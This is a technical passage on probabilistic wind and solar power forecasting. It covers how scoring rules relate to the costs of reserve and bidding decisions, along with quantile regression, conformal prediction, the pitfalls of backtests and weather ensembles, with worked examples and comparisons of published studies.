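For example, with 196 MW of reserve and a shortfall of 250 MW, the left side is £1,960 + £21,600 = £23,560. On the right, the pinball loss is 0.975 × 54 = 52.65 MW, so the total is £2,500 + £21,060 = £23,560. The forecast doesn't affect c × S, so ranking forecasts by this operator's costs is the same as ranking them by their pinball loss at the 97.5% level. The wind farm's imbalance loss is likewise (s + d) times the pinball loss at level s ÷ (s + d).

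Each level of the pinball loss therefore corresponds to users with a particular ratio of costs. The CRPS adds up the pinball loss over all levels, so it is proportional to the average cost for an imaginary population of users whose levels are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and who all have the same amount of money at stake.

If one forecast has a lower pinball loss than another at every quantile level, using it costs all of these users less. A lower CRPS alone may reduce costs for most of them but raise costs for the others. Buyers of reserve are likely to be among those whose costs rise, because they need levels near the end of the range.

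### A better CRPS and a higher bill

The true shortfall distribution for the operator above is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 MW. Forecast A has the right mean but a standard deviation of 80 MW, as it would if the forecaster counted wind errors but not demand errors. Forecast B has the right standard deviation but a mean of 30 MW. In each case, the operator buys reserve up to the forecast's 97.5% quantile.

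| | True distribution | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation (MW) | 0 and 100 | 0 and 80 | 30 and 100 |
| Expected CRPS (MW) | 56.4 | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| Reserve held (MW) | 196 | 157 | 226 |
| Chance that the reserve is too small | 2.5% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Cost of holding reserve | £1,960 | £1,568 | £2,260 |
| Expected cost of uncovered shortfall | £378 | £1,002 | £165 |
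| Total expected cost for the hour | £2,338 | £2,570 | £2,425 |

A has the better CRPS but costs the operator £145 an hour more than B. A saves on reserve but leaves an average of 2.5 MWh uncovered, at £400 per MWh. B's bias is on the cautious side, but B would still cost less than A if the bias went the other way. With its mean at −30 MW, B would have the same CRPS and a total cost of about £2,466.

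For an operator whose shortfalls cost £50 per MWh instead of £400, A becomes the cheaper forecast. That operator buys up to the 80% quantile and pays about £1,421 with A and £1,457 with B, against an optimum of £1,400. A is cheaper at every quantile level from about 7% to about 91%, and B is cheaper outside that range. A has the better CRPS because it is cheaper at most levels.

An operator with a long enough record of outcomes can easily find and repair both flaws. A's PIT histogram would be U-shaped and B's would slope. Widening A by a quarter, or subtracting 30 MW from B, gives the true distribution. So the conflict between score and cost here comes entirely from miscalibration.

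A forecast is ideal if it states the correct distribution given the information it is based on. If one of two ideal forecasts uses all of the other's information and more, it is at least as good for every user. Holzmann and Eulert proved this theorem in 2014. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) report it in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* and add that forecasts are hardly ever ideal in practice.

### Murphy diagrams

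If the score depends on the user, a forecaster with many users needs to compare forecasts for all of them at once. Ehm and colleagues proposed a plot for this and named it after Murphy, who had used similar ones in 1977.

The plot is based on yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an operator can pay a factory £1,000 to stand ready to cut its demand. If the shortfall exceeds 150 MW and the factory isn't ready, the operator has to spend £10,000 on emergency purchases. Paying the factory is worthwhile if the chance of such a shortfall is above 10%, the ratio of the cost to the loss. As *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains for rain forecasts, this is the same as acting whenever the 90% quantile is above the threshold, here 150 MW. The rule works only if the forecast is calibrated, since otherwise the stated 90% quantile is some other quantile.

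If the operator pays and no shortfall comes, it wastes £1,000. If it doesn't pay and the shortfall comes, it spends £9,000 more than it would have with perfect foresight. Ehm and colleagues express these losses as an elementary score, in which a false alarm scores 0.1, a miss scores 0.9 and a correct decision scores zero. A Murphy diagram plots the average elementary score of a 90% quantile forecast against the threshold, so users who care about a shortfall of 50 MW or 300 MW can each find their score on the curve. The area under the curve equals the pinball loss at the 90% level.

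If one forecast's curve is never above another's, that forecast is at least as good for every user who acts on that quantile, whatever their threshold. Ehm and colleagues prove that it also scores at least as well on every valid scoring function for the quantile, because each of these functions is a weighted mix of elementary scores. If the curves cross, which forecast is better depends on the user. The curves are simple to compare on past data, because they can only jump at values that one of the forecasts or the outcome took.

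Ehm and colleagues applied this to forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy center in the Pacific Northwest, over 5,136 hours in 2003. One model used the current wind regime and conditions at other sites, and the other was a simple autoregression, which predicts from the recent past. The actual wind speed was below the 90% quantile 89.7% of the time for the regime model and 90.9% for the autoregression, so both were well calibrated. The regime model's quantile was sharper, averaging 9.2 m/s against 9.7 m/s, and the model also did better on the Murphy diagram.

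Clear results like this one may be uncommon. In an artificial dataset that imitates a public forecasting survey, ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster was at least as good as the other for every user in only three of the 45 possible pairs.

### Where the simple rules stop

The reserve and bidding rules treat each hour separately, ignore location, and assume known, constant prices. *Wind Energy* lists most of these assumptions as simplifications, and dropping any of them can change the best decision.

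**Network limits.** Suppose all 196 MW of reserve is in the north, and the line to the south can carry only another 100 MW. If the south is 150 MW short, 50 MW of demand stays uncovered even though the operator bought the right total. To choose where to hold reserve, the operator needs a forecast of how errors in different places are related.

Suppose the stations already running can provide 180 MW of reserve, and any more would mean starting another station for £5,000. With 180 MW, the expected cost of uncovered shortfalls is about £570 an hour. Even if the new station removed all of that cost, it would have to run for about nine hours to recover the £5,000. If the extra reserve is needed for less time than that, the operator should stay at 180 MW, although the rule gives 196 MW. A small improvement in the forecast therefore either leaves the decision unchanged or changes whether the operator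 starts the station, saving thousands of pounds.

The bidding rule assumes that the owner is too small to affect prices. A large owner can raise the day-ahead price by selling less, so s and d depend on x. If a storm arrives late, all the wind farms in a region are short at once, and the imbalance price is likely to rise just when they have to buy. Even a small owner who uses the average imbalance price in the formula therefore underestimates the cost of a deficit and sells too much.

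**Unknown shortfall costs.** The shortfall cost v is the least certain number in the reserve calculation, because a shortfall can mean anything from an expensive import to disconnecting customers. If v is £4,000 per MWh and not £400, the best level is 99.75% and the best reserve is 281 MW. An operator who knows the true distribution but wrongly uses £400 would hold 196 MW and expect to pay about £5,740 an hour instead of £3,100. That mistake costs more than ten times as much as using forecast A instead of the true distribution did in the example above.

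Both rules also minimise the average cost. An owner who could go bankrupt after one very bad week may reasonably accept a higher average cost in return for smaller losses on the worst days.

### Training a forecast on the cost of a decision

Forecasters usually train a model to reduce its errors and then hand its output to whoever makes the decision. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, calls this "predict-then-optimize" and points out that better accuracy does not necessarily produce better decisions. Value-oriented training, also called decision-focused learning, instead adjusts the model to reduce the cost of decisions based on its forecasts.

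Fitting a model with the pinball loss at level 1 − c/v is a simple case of training a forecast on the cost of the decision it informs, since that loss is the reserve buyer's cost. Larger decisions, such as scheduling power stations, have no such formula. An optimisation program computes the schedule from the forecast, and the training method has to calculate how the schedule would change if the forecast changed.

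*Improving Sequential Market Coordination via Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a day-ahead market followed by a real-time market. For each past day, the model forecasts the wind output. A simulated day-ahead market then finds the cheapest schedule that uses no more wind than the forecast, within the limits of the power lines and of how fast stations can change output. A simulated real-time market corrects that schedule for the actual wind at the lowest cost, by raising the output of some stations, lowering that of others or spilling wind. The training loss is the total cost of both stages.

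Both markets are linear programs, so the total cost is piecewise linear in the forecast. As long as the same lines and stations are at their limits, each extra megawatt in the forecast changes the cost by the same amount, and training uses this slope to adjust the model. The resulting forecast generally differs from the expected output, because the cost of raising output at short notice differs from the cost of lowering it.

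Researchers have proposed auctions that use the whole forecast distribution and account for real-time costs when setting the day-ahead schedule. Such auctions would not need a value-oriented forecast. But Zhang and colleagues note that it is hard to guarantee in these auctions that the market collects enough money to pay everyone and that each generator recovers its costs. A value-oriented forecast leaves the existing auction as it is and changes only the number used as input.

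The method still has some of the limits of the simple rules. Zhang and colleagues treat demand as known and, following European practice, leave out the decision to start a station. For American markets, they suggest training on a simplified problem in which a station can be partly on, which only approximates start-up costs. Peršak and Anjos extend the training in *Decision-Focused Forecasting* (2024) to sequences of decisions in which each choice limits the next. For example, a battery fully discharged now has no energy left to sell in the evening. They report better results than existing approaches on a battery trading task.

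### Other users of the same forecast

A forecast trained for one decision can mislead anyone who uses it for another. Suppose the 100 MW farm's forecaster trains a model on the owner's imbalance costs, so that it gives 29 MW for tomorrow evening. A grid operator who reads this as the expected output will underestimate it by 17 MW. If a hundred similar farms do the same, the operator's total will be about 1,700 MW too low, and it will commit unneeded power stations. The forecast also stops suiting the owner when prices change. If surpluses become as costly as deficits, the owner should sell the median, which a model trained on the old prices can't supply. A calibrated distribution still contains the right quantile for each user.

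One model can be trained for several decisions. A survey also called *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) describes two designs, one with a single forecast that works reasonably well for all the decisions and one with a separate output for each. With both, the forecaster has to know the decisions in advance, because training can't target decisions it doesn't include. That is a serious drawback for a national weather service, or for an operator like NESO that plans to publish its forecasts to a whole market.

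Changing a forecast before it is used can also reduce its error but lead to a worse decision. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) studied this with price forecasts for battery trading in India's day-ahead market, where prices are capped. A battery earns money from the difference between high and low prices, so training a model on the battery's profits does little to keep the overall price level right. Suppose the true prices are 50 and 90 and the model forecasts 90 and 130. The difference is correct, so the battery trades as it should. If the battery's operator then cuts the forecast off at a price cap of 100, the average error falls from 40 to 25, but the forecast difference shrinks to 10. That is too small to cover the energy lost in charging and discharging (say 15%), so the battery misses a profitable trade.

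*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* proposes tying the forecast's level to that of a conventional forecast before use. On the Indian data, it also found that a simple average of three statistical forecasts earned more than every decision-focused model it tested.

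## Tests on past data: statistical methods that turn weather forecasts into power distributions

Most forecasters train their models to minimize forecast errors rather than the cost of one decision, so that many users can share the same forecasts. They fit a statistical method to an archive of past weather forecasts and power output, and the method turns a new weather forecast into a distribution of output. They can also backtest the method by fitting it to some of the years in the archive, forecasting a later year as if it hadn't happened yet, and scoring the forecast.

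### Quantile regression with lines and with trees

Linear quantile regression calculates each quantile as a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are 51 forecasts of a plant's output, one from each member of a weather ensemble. The forecast quantile at level α is then

q = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅₁f₅₁,

where f₁ to f₅₁ are the 51 forecasts. The forecaster picks the weights β that give the lowest average pinball loss at level α over the past data. This brings the sum close to the α quantile, and the forecaster doesn't have to assume any shape for the distribution.

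Each quantile level needs its own fit, and nothing keeps the fits consistent. Suppose the fits for the 100 MW farm use one input x and give 3 + 0.4x for the 10% quantile and x for the median. When x is 42 MW, the two quantiles are about 20 and 42 MW. When x is 4 MW, they are 4.6 and 4 MW, which is impossible because the 10% quantile can't be higher than the median. The simplest repair for this "quantile crossing" is to sort the quantiles into ascending order.

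A straight line also fits the power curve badly if the input is wind speed. Gradient-boosted trees replace the line with hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree sorts hours into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the forecast wind speed is above 8 m/s or whether the wind comes from the south-west, and adds a number to the power forecast for each group. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

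The pinball loss determines the direction of each correction. At the 10% level, each past hour with output above the current forecast pulls the forecast up with a weight of 0.1, and each hour with output below it pulls the forecast down with a weight of 0.9. Each group's forecast therefore settles where about 10% of its hours lie below it. Trees can learn the flat and steep parts of the power curve, and the wind directions in which turbines shelter one another, without having them written into the model.

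CAISO uses quantile regression to set one of its requirements, and boosted trees have done well in forecasting competitions. Later sections cover both.

### Distributional regression

Distributional regression assumes a shape for the distribution and predicts the few numbers that define it. The standard version is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting and co-authors introduced for weather forecasts in 2005. It fits a normal or similar distribution to the mean and variance of the ensemble:

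forecast mean = a + b × ensemble mean

forecast variance = c + d × ensemble variance.

The forecaster chooses a, b, c and d to minimise the average CRPS over the past data. The parameters a and b correct forecasts that are regularly too high or too low, and c and d correct the spread. For example, suppose the ensemble for the 100 MW farm has a mean of 42 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, and the fit gives a = 2, b = 0.9, c = 50 and d = 2. The forecast mean is then 2 + 0.9 × 42 = 39.8 MW. The forecast variance is 50 + 2 × 100 = 250, so the standard deviation rises from 10 to 15.8 MW. The fit usually widens the spread because raw ensembles tend to be too narrow.

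A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, but a farm's output lies between zero and its capacity. EMOS for power therefore moves all the probability below zero to exactly zero, and all the probability above capacity to exactly capacity. For a 100 MW farm whose forecast has a mean of 90 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW, the unadjusted normal distribution gives a 31% chance of more than 100 MW, which the adjustment turns into a 31% chance of exactly 100 MW.

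A distributional regression network replaces the two EMOS formulas with a neural network that outputs the mean and the spread and is also trained on the CRPS. The network can take other inputs, such as temperature and the hour of the day, and can fit curved relationships. It has thousands of weights, compared with four or five in EMOS, so it usually needs more past data. Natural gradient boosting instead uses one set of decision trees to predict the mean and another to predict the spread.

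### Neural networks that output quantiles

A quantile regression neural network is a flexible model trained with the pinball loss. It might have 51 outputs, one for each quantile level, and training minimises their combined loss. A single network therefore predicts all the quantiles without assuming a shape for the distribution.

The quantiles can still cross, so that a higher level gets a lower quantile. Two common network designs prevent this. A Bernstein quantile network outputs the coefficients of a polynomial that gives the quantile for any level between 0 and 100%. Its coefficients can never decrease from one to the next, so the quantile never falls as the level rises. A non-crossing network instead has a last layer that can only output a rising sequence of quantiles.

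### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A model fitted by any of these methods may still give 80% intervals that contain only 70% of new outcomes, for instance because it follows accidental patterns in the past data. Conformal prediction repairs the intervals afterwards, using a set of hours that the forecaster kept out of the fitting. The most common version for quantile forecasts, conformalized quantile regression, has three steps:

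1. For each of the n held-back hours, calculate a score, which is the larger of (lower limit − outcome) and (outcome − upper limit). The score is positive if the outcome fell outside the interval and negative if it fell well inside.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × (target coverage), rounded up.
3. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that score, or inwards if it is negative.

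With 99 held-back hours and a target of 80%, the forecaster takes the 80th smallest score. If that score is 6 MW, the farm's interval of 20 to 77 MW widens to 14 to 83 MW.

The guarantee is that

target ≤ P(outcome falls in the interval) ≤ target + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the hours would not change their joint probabilities. If the new hour is exchangeable with the 99 held-back ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The new outcome falls inside the adjusted interval when its score ranks 80th or lower, which has a probability of exactly 80%. Nothing in this argument depends on the quality of the model. A poor model gets wide intervals, but they have the right coverage.

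The coverage guarantee holds only on average over all hours. An 80% interval might contain 95% of outcomes under clear skies and 50% under broken cloud. Forecast errors also aren't exchangeable, because those in neighbouring hours resemble each other and January's differ from June's. Without exchangeability the guarantee doesn't hold, so a forecaster has to check coverage on later data.

*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* tries to limit the damage by giving more weight to held-back hours that resemble the hour being forecast. It compares hours by recent output, time of day and year, position between sunrise and sunset, and forecast weather. The method builds on an earlier theorem, which says that

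shortfall in coverage ≤ sum of (weight of each held-back hour × dissimilarity of that hour).

The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the probabilities of the whole series would change if the held-back hour and the new hour swapped places. Giving similar hours more weight should reduce the sum. The theorem supports this approach, but an operator can't use it to calculate how large tomorrow's shortfall could be, because nobody can observe the dissimilarity directly.

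### Solar: correcting the sunlight, the power or both

A solar forecaster often converts sunlight forecasts into power forecasts with a model chain, a series of physical formulas that account for the sun's position, the tilt of the panels, their temperature and the losses in the electrical equipment. Running the chain for every ensemble member produces an ensemble of power forecasts. The forecaster can correct the sunlight forecasts that go into the chain, the power forecasts that come out, or both.

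Horat, Klerings and Lerch (2024), in *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting*, compared these choices for the Jacumba solar plant in southern California, which produces up to about 20 MW. They used a 50-member ensemble of day-ahead sunlight forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (the next section explains how such ensembles are made). They fitted EMOS and neural networks to data from July 2017 to the end of 2019 and tested them on 2020. The raw ensemble was far too narrow, so its 96% intervals for sunlight contained only 31% of daytime outcomes.

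| What the forecaster corrects | Best CRPS for power (MW) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | |
| Sunlight only | 0.64 | 7% |
| Power only | 0.29 | 57% |
| Sunlight and power | 0.29 | 57% |
| No model chain: a network predicts power directly | 0.30 | 57% |

Correcting the sunlight forecasts improved them by up to 25% in CRPS. But the model chain overestimated power in the morning and underestimated it in the afternoon, and correcting its input can't remove those errors. Correcting the power forecasts removes errors from both the sunlight forecasts and the chain, which is probably why correcting the sunlight as well added almost nothing. The correction also has to vary with the time of day. EMOS with a single set of coefficients for all hours did much worse than the other methods because it couldn't undo a bias that changes sign at midday.

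The 57% probably overstates the benefit at a typical plant. The dataset's "actual" output for Jacumba was simulated, so part of the error that the correction removed may have been a disagreement between two sets of formulas. A later study of plants with metered output, described below, found gains of 11 to 15%.

The ranking of the results looks more robust than their size, because wind power gives a similar ranking. *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts* (2020) found that correcting only the weather forecasts did not improve the power forecasts and sometimes made them worse, while correcting the power had the largest effect. Correcting the power is also less work, because it takes one correction instead of one for each weather variable (four in that study).

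### Seven methods at seven Hungarian plants

Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2026) followed up on the finding about where to correct by comparing correction methods in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*. They forecast the output of seven Hungarian solar plants at 15-minute intervals, 24 to 48 hours ahead. They used a detailed model chain with each plant's design data to convert the 51 members of the European Centre's ensemble into power. They then corrected the power forecasts with each method, fitting on data from 2019–2022 and testing on 2023.

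| Method | CRPS (% of average daytime output) | Improvement on the raw ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 21.33 | |
| EMOS | 18.95 | 11.1% |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65 | 12.6% |
| Distributional regression network | 18.58 | 12.9% |
| Quantile regression neural network | 18.18 | 14.7% |

The Bernstein and non-crossing networks scored within 0.02 points of the plain quantile network, and at each of the seven plants one of these three had the best score. Their lead over the other methods was statistically significant but small. Replacing EMOS with the best network lowered the CRPS by 4%, while applying EMOS to the raw ensemble lowered it by 11%. An operator who uses raw ensembles has more to gain from correcting them at all than from choosing between correction methods.

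The networks that output quantiles did better because the others could only predict a bell curve. On mornings when the weather forecast showed a clear sky, the bell-curve methods gave narrow intervals around high power output. The quantile methods' intervals extended much further down, to allow for days when the clear-sky forecast was wrong.

Gneiting and colleagues got a similar result at seven American stations, in the comparison that an earlier section used to illustrate sharpness. The narrow but overconfident network was a distributional regression network, and the better one was a Bernstein quantile network. The Bernstein network's CRPS was only 1 to 4% lower, but its pinball loss for the 8% quantile of sunlight was 8 to 18% lower at six of the seven stations. Buyers of reserve depend on those low quantiles, so the choice of method matters more to them than the difference in CRPS suggests.

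More flexible methods also need more data. Mayer and colleagues had four years of data for fitting, and even EMOS got worse when they shortened that period. They suggest that methods that assume a fixed distribution shape may do better where records are short. At Jacumba, with two and a half years of data, EMOS fitted separately to each hour of the day came within 4% of the best network.

### Tree methods for Belgian offshore wind

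Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, tested tree-based methods on all nine Belgian offshore wind farms, which together have 399 turbines and just over 2 GW of capacity. They fitted the models to hourly data from 2021 to 2023 and tested day-ahead forecasts on data from 2024. Their "ensemble" was five forecasts from different weather models, all for one point in the middle of the offshore zone.

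Three of the methods used boosted trees: conformalized quantile regression, natural gradient boosting with a normal distribution, and a diffusion model. Training the diffusion model involves adding random noise to past power outputs in stages until only noise remains, then fitting the trees to reverse those stages for a given weather forecast. To make a forecast, the model starts from random noise and reverses the stages. Repeating this 50 times gives a sample of 50 possible power outputs.

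| Method | MAE (% of capacity) | CRPS (% of capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's power curve | 16.9 | |
| Physical model of wakes | 11.9 | |
| Gaussian process (normal distribution, no trees) | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Natural gradient boosting | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Diffusion model | 8.0 | 5.6 |

As in Hungary, the methods that assumed a normal distribution did worse. The gap was widest in light winds, when turbines barely turn. In those conditions, natural gradient boosting had a CRPS of 1.4% of capacity, twice that of conformalized quantile regression, and its intervals included negative output. The diffusion model had the best average scores, but it beat conformalized quantile regression by only 0.1 points of CRPS. It also takes far longer to run, though at 0.3 seconds for each hour predicted, the extra time hardly matters for day-ahead forecasting.

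The weather inputs affected the error more than the choice between these methods did. With all five weather forecasts, the diffusion model's MAE was 17% lower than its average with a single forecast, and 23% lower than with the worst single forecast. Switching from the Gaussian process to the diffusion model reduced the MAE by 5%. A forecaster with a limited budget would probably do better to buy a second and third weather forecast before a more elaborate model.

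### Conformal intervals on real data

*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* applied its method to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's day-ahead solar forecasts for 2019, which cover 1,149 sites in the grids of Texas, the Midwest and the central plains. The method used January and February for the first calibration and updated the correction every day after that. These are the results for each grid's total solar output, with 90% intervals. The interval scores are percentages of capacity.

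| Grid | | Original forecasts | Plain conformal | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Coverage | 77.5% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| | Interval score | 34.6 | 32.4 | 27.4 |
| Midwest | Coverage | 82.1% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| | Interval score | 13.9 | 13.9 | 10.4 |
| Central plains | Coverage | 80.9% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| | Interval score | 18.5 | 18.2 | 12.3 |

Plain conformal prediction corrected most of the error in coverage but hardly improved the score, because it widens every hour's interval by the same amount. The context-aware version can widen the interval for hours that are hard to forecast and narrow it for easier ones, and its score was 15 to 32% better than the plain version's.

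Single sites were harder to forecast. In Texas, the original 90% intervals contained only 47.9% of outcomes at the average site. Plain conformal prediction raised this to 90.1%, but the average interval grew from 21% of capacity to 48%. The context-aware interval was still 46% of capacity wide, and its score was only 3% better than the plain version's. This may be partly because the Texas version had no weather forecasts as input. Conformal prediction can accurately measure a forecast's uncertainty for an operator, but it adds no information about the next day's clouds unless the forecaster supplies some.

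Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026), in *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, tested whether one method with the same settings works in different climates. They used hourly data from 2020 to 2025 for Phoenix, De Bilt in the Netherlands, Cape Town and Seville to forecast sunlight and wind speed 1 to 12 hours ahead. The method averages seven boosted-tree models and widens the prediction interval when they disagree. It calibrates the upper and lower ends of the interval separately and, for sunlight, uses a separate threshold for each hour of the day.

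The prediction intervals were meant to cover 95% of outcomes. For sunlight, the new method covered 95.5 to 95.8% of daylight outcomes on average across the sites, compared with 89.5 to 92.3% for six simpler models with plain conformal intervals. One hour ahead, its interval score was 35% better than that of the best simpler model, and twelve hours ahead it was 16% better. For wind speed, the simpler models also reached the target, and twelve hours ahead the new method's interval score was no better than theirs.

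Gangwar and colleagues attribute the low solar coverage to intervals of constant width. But in their own step-by-step test, a constant-width interval around the average of the seven models covered 95.2 to 96.3%, which casts doubt on this explanation. Coverage may instead have been low because the calibration of the simpler models included the night, when solar errors are zero. If half the hours are dark, missing 5% of all hours means missing about 10% of the daylight ones, which is close to the six models' miss rate.

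The same test gives better evidence for adapting the interval's width. Varying the width with the models' disagreement and setting the upper and lower ends separately improved the solar interval score by 13 to 29%. Splitting the calibration data by season as well as hour made the score 8 to 12% worse, because each group then had too few hours to give a steady threshold.

### Where backtests mislead

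Backtests work well for ranking methods that receive the same inputs for the same hours. They also make it easy to detect poor calibration, since a year of data can show that a 90% interval contains only half the outcomes. Their scores are a less reliable guide to how a forecast will perform in use.

The most serious problem is data leakage, where information from the test period gets into the model. In the simplest case, a forecaster divides hours at random between fitting and testing. An hour in the test set then has neighbours in the fitting set with nearly the same weather, so the model can score well by remembering them. The Belgian study shows how much better a model can score on data it has already seen. A version of the diffusion model without tuned settings had a CRPS of 1.8% of capacity on the data used to fit it and 6.0% on the following year.

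Leakage can also be harder to spot. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (Flanagan, Kasha and colleagues, 2026) predicted sunlight in Austin and Seattle with one network for the expected value and another for the distribution of the first network's errors. To guard against one kind of leakage, they calculated each year's errors from a model fitted to the other nineteen years, then tested on 2022–2024. For Seattle, their best version scored better a day ahead (a CRPS of 8.8 W/m²) than one hour ahead (9.2 W/m²).

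Forecasts normally get worse as they reach further ahead, and this one used no weather forecast, only recent conditions at the site and in 24 surrounding regions. The best network in the comparison by Gneiting and colleagues used a weather forecast, and its day-ahead CRPS at the seven stations was between 28 and 56 W/m². The sites and data differ, but a gap this large is a reason to suspect that the inputs included information from the hours being forecast. Flanagan and colleagues checked that the networks weren't copying a time-shifted version of the past signal, but that check would not detect a leak through the other inputs. Their calibration results are also hard to reconcile, because the two-network method passed a test on its PIT histogram but its 95% intervals contained only 90.8 to 92.5% of outcomes.

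Weak references make a method look better than it is. In Belgium, the diffusion model's MAE was 53% lower than that of the manufacturer's power curve, 33% lower than the wake model's and 5% lower than the Gaussian process's. A reader who saw only the first figure would overestimate how much the model improves on other methods. Flanagan and colleagues compared their method mainly with simpler versions of itself and did not include persistence or climatology.

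Most backtests also cover few sites and a single test year. Horat and colleagues had one plant. The nine Belgian farms are close together, so one badly forecast storm affects them all, and they provide much less evidence about weather than nine scattered farms would. Among the Hungarian plants, the best method improved on the raw ensemble by 11.9% to 19.3%. That spread is about twice the average gap between the best and worst methods, so the gain at one plant is a poor guide to the gain at another.

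A growing fleet causes a different problem. Suppose national wind capacity rises from 30 GW in the fitting years to 36 GW in the year of use. On a day when output reaches 90% of capacity, the fleet would have produced 27 GW before and now produces 32.4 GW. A tree model fitted to gigawatts can't forecast much above the highest output in its data, so its forecast will be several gigawatts too low. Dividing output by capacity fixes most of this, but new farms may stand in windier places or use larger turbines. New farms nearby can also reduce the output of an old one by taking wind from it, which is why the Belgian wake model includes the Dutch turbines across the border. Studies usually avoid these complications by choosing sites whose capacity hardly changes, so their scores don't measure how well a method works when capacity grows.

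Output records also need cleaning, and how this is done affects the score. Bruninx and colleagues removed hours with probable curtailment from the fitting data, about 5 to 6% of the total. Mayer and colleagues dropped every daytime reading of zero output, which they took as a sign of a fault or maintenance. Removing these hours is reasonable for comparing methods, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which hours to drop, and an operator has to cover the missing power either way.

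Finally, a backtest may use information that would have arrived too late. The European Centre's forecast that starts from midnight UTC came out at about 06:44 UTC in June 2025, so a backtest couldn't realistically use it for a decision at 03:00. Mayer and colleagues chose that forecast because it arrives before the Hungarian auction closes at noon, and Bruninx and colleagues used only weather forecasts published before the Belgian deadline. Gangwar and colleagues, by contrast, took their inputs from a reanalysis, a record of past weather reconstructed afterwards by combining measurements with a weather model. A control room wouldn't have that record for the latest few hours, which matter most to a forecast one hour ahead.

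The context-aware method has a subtler version of this problem. Its inputs include recent actual output, and to show how it avoids using future data, the paper gives the example of a forecast calibrated in the middle of the day that excludes only the later hours. An interval calibrated at midday would come too late for the day-ahead auction. The method's advantage over the original day-ahead forecasts may therefore come partly from newer information. Plain conformal prediction doesn't get the same benefit because it ignores the context.

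Weather models also change. The European Centre refined its ensemble's grid from 18 km to 9 km on 27 June 2023, halfway through the Hungarian test year, so the corrections that Mayer and colleagues had fitted to the old version had to work on the new one. Forecasters in live operation face the same problem at every upgrade, and they have no archive of the new model's forecasts to refit to unless the weather service reruns it for past dates.

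## Tests on past data: weather ensembles from physics and from machine learning

The methods in the last section all start from an existing weather forecast. In Belgium, adding more weather forecasts reduced the error more than using a better statistical method did. Forecasters can now choose between physical ensembles, which solve the equations of the atmosphere many times, and machine-learned ensembles, which come from neural networks fitted to decades of past weather.

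### Building an ensemble from physics

According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and its American counterpart began running ensembles routinely in 1992. ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), now produces 51 forecasts on a 9 km grid four times a day, up to 15 days ahead.

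One of the 51 starts from ECMWF's best estimate of the current weather, known as the analysis. The other 50 start from slightly different states. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) gives the recipe, which in words is

starting state of member i = analysis + (estimate i − average estimate) + random mix of fast-growing patterns.

The estimates come from repeating the analysis several times with small random changes to its inputs, so they differ most where observations are sparse. The fast-growing patterns, called singular vectors, are the small disturbances that the model's equations amplify most over the first days of a forecast. ECMWF multiplies them by random numbers and tunes the size of those numbers until the ensemble is calibrated.

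An ensemble needs to vary the model as well as its starting state, because the model is imperfect. A model with 9 km cells can't represent individual gusts or small clouds, so it estimates their effect with approximate formulas. Each ensemble member applies different random changes to these approximations as it runs.

Raw ensembles are usually too narrow near the ground. The model predicts an average over a grid cell, while a turbine stands at one point in it. Suppose the members have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, which is right for the cell average, and the wind at the farm differs from that average by an independent amount, also with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The total standard deviation is then 1.4 m/s, and the ensemble's 80% interval contains only about 63% of outcomes. The members also share the same smoothed hills and approximate formulas. If these make the wind at a site 1 m/s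 too slow, nearly every member has the same error, and adding members won't reveal it.

### Two sources of uncertainty at 73 British wind farms

Even with a perfect weather forecast, a wind farm's output would be somewhat uncertain because of wakes, broken turbines and local wind. In *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, Dantas and Browell (2025) modelled this weather-to-power uncertainty separately from the weather uncertainty, then combined the two for lead times of 6 to 162 hours.

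They first fitted boosted trees that turn weather into the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of output. To keep weather errors out of this step, they used only analyses and six-hour forecasts, which are close to the actual weather. They then ran each of the 50 ensemble members through the trees and put a bell curve around each result. The curve's centre is the 50% quantile, and

standard deviation = λ₀ + λ₁ × (75% quantile − 25% quantile).

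Suppose three ensemble members forecast outputs of 30, 42 and 60 MW for the 100 MW farm. Used alone, these forecasts imply no chance of an output below 20 MW. Averaging three bell curves centred on them, each with a standard deviation of 8.5 MW, gives a chance of about 4%.

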